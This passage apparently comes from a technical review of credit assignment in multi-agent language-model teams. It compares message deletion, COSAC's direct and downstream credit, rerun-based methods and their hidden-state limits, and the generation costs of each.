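*Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares deleting a message with replacing it with neutral text of the same length. Five agents propose answers, and an integrator reads all five before giving its own. For a group of messages that had helped the integrator despite containing wrong answers, keeping the message raised accuracy by 25.5 points compared with deleting it and by 20.0 points compared with replacing it, so most of the benefit came from the messages' content rather than their length.

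One of their cases shows why a program can't judge a message just by checking its answer. All five proposals for a metal-rolling problem were wrong, but one contained a formula that gave the right result. With all five messages, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 runs. Without the message containing the formula, it was right in none of 20. When a different wrong message was removed instead, it was right in 19 of 20. The formula's value depended on what else the integrator read, so deleting one message at a time measures a message's value only alongside the others in that set. This was a selected example, and the evidence that wrong answers can help was much weaker with a second model.

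### COSAC: direct and downstream effects

C3 needs a score for every rerun. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, estimate the same kind of credit without extra scores. They extend Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility to agents that act in a fixed order. The baseline for agent k is the team reward expected from the messages before its turn, averaged over what it and all later agents might write. Subtracting this baseline from G gives the sequential aristocrat utility. Averaged over the later agents' replies, the agent's credit is

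A_k = E[G | earlier messages and agent k's message] − E[G | earlier messages].

To estimate this, COSAC first fits a simple model in which the team reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. The later agents then write new continuations, which the fitted model scores in place of the real scorer. The terms for earlier agents are the same on both sides of the subtraction, so they cancel. That leaves a direct effect, from agent k's own term, and a downstream effect, from the change in what later agents do.

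Suppose a planner chooses plans A and B equally often. The planner's own term is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, and the solver's expected term is 0.5 after A and 0.3 after B.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Downstream effect | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total credit | +0.05 | −0.05 |

Counting only the direct effect would favour plan B, although plan A is better for the team. In simulated teams of simple agents, leaving out the downstream effect did little harm when later agents mostly ignored earlier ones, but it slowed learning when they followed the earlier agents closely.

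The sum has the same weakness as VDN's when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. In one test, two agents each picked a number, and the team earned 1 if both numbers were even or both odd, and lost 1 otherwise. COSAC learned this game more slowly than MAGRPO until the researchers added a term for every pair of actions, and then it learned faster.

Free text is also difficult to handle because the model needs a limited number of possible actions. For coding tasks, COSAC sorts each agent's messages into four to eight groups with similar wording or meaning. Two programs that differ by one character may fall into the same group even if only one works. The number of pair terms also grows quickly. With four agents and eight groups per agent, there are 384 pair terms, more than the 360 attempts in a whole training run.

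In the simulated teams, COSAC learned slightly more slowly than MAGRPO with two agents but faster with six or more. It also learned faster than MAGRPO on ten science questions, where four small language models answered in turn. Both tests limited the number of scored answers, and C3 did worst in both. On the science questions, it had only ten scored answers per round to divide among four agents.

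On ten coding tasks, COSAC's average reward during training was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for MAGRPO. One task, converting degrees to radians, accounted for 81% of the difference, and in 22 of 30 paired runs both methods finished with the same reward. The teams trained on each question or task separately, so these results show how quickly a team learns problems it has already seen, not how well it handles new ones.

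### When a text record is not enough

Rerunning from a saved record is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. In the first, the program has recorded all of it, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next, and can restore it. In the second, something random is missing, but the program can draw it again in the same way, so the credit is still right on average but noisier. In the third, something hidden affects the outcome and the program can neither restore nor redraw it, so C3 loses its guarantee.

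Agents that act on the outside world easily create hidden state. If an agent deletes a row from a database, going back to an earlier point in the transcript does not bring the row back, so a rerun would test the alternative message under different conditions from the original. The program also has to restore the database, whether it resamples a message or deletes it and reruns the later agents.

Even teams that work only in text do not always produce the same result twice. Yang and colleagues ran the integrator twice on identical input, using the setting that should remove randomness from its choice of words. In 2.1% of cases with one model and 7.3% with another, one answer was right and the other wrong. A single rerun can therefore make a useless message look helpful or harmful. Averaging over several reruns reduces this error as long as the variation is random and does not favour one message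 over another.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods for a planner and a solver when each method gets eight scored answers per problem. It assumes that COSAC draws four continuations per attempt, as in its language-model experiments.

| Method | How it uses the eight scores | Messages written |
|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO | Eight separate attempts | 16 |
| CCPO | Four attempts by the pair and four by the solver alone | 12 |
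| C3 | Two plans with four answers each | 10 |
| COSAC | Eight separate attempts, plus 32 unscored answers | 48 |

C3 generates the fewest messages because several answers share a plan, but it also tries only two plans instead of eight. Training with the longer limit took 120 million tokens for C3, 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO. With three agents, the totals were 418, 616 and 703 million.

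This saving would disappear if a program examined every message in a long chain. Trying four alternatives at each of ten decision points, with four continuations each, would take about 760 messages per problem, whereas 16 ordinary attempts would take 160. In the coding tasks, COSAC's four agents wrote 336 messages per round, compared with 48 under MAGRPO, although each method ran the unit tests on only 12 programs. COSAC is therefore most attractive when scoring an answer takes much more time or other resources than writing one, for example when the score comes from a physical experiment.

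When agents work in parallel, deleting a message may not require the models to generate any more text. Ben-Gal and Tong study teams in which several models propose answers and a router picks one. If the program removes one proposal, the others remain, and it can use the router's probabilities to estimate how the team would have done without it. In training on grade-school math problems, teams of nine agents learned faster with this kind of removal signal than with the shared reward, and they tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, there was no clear difference.
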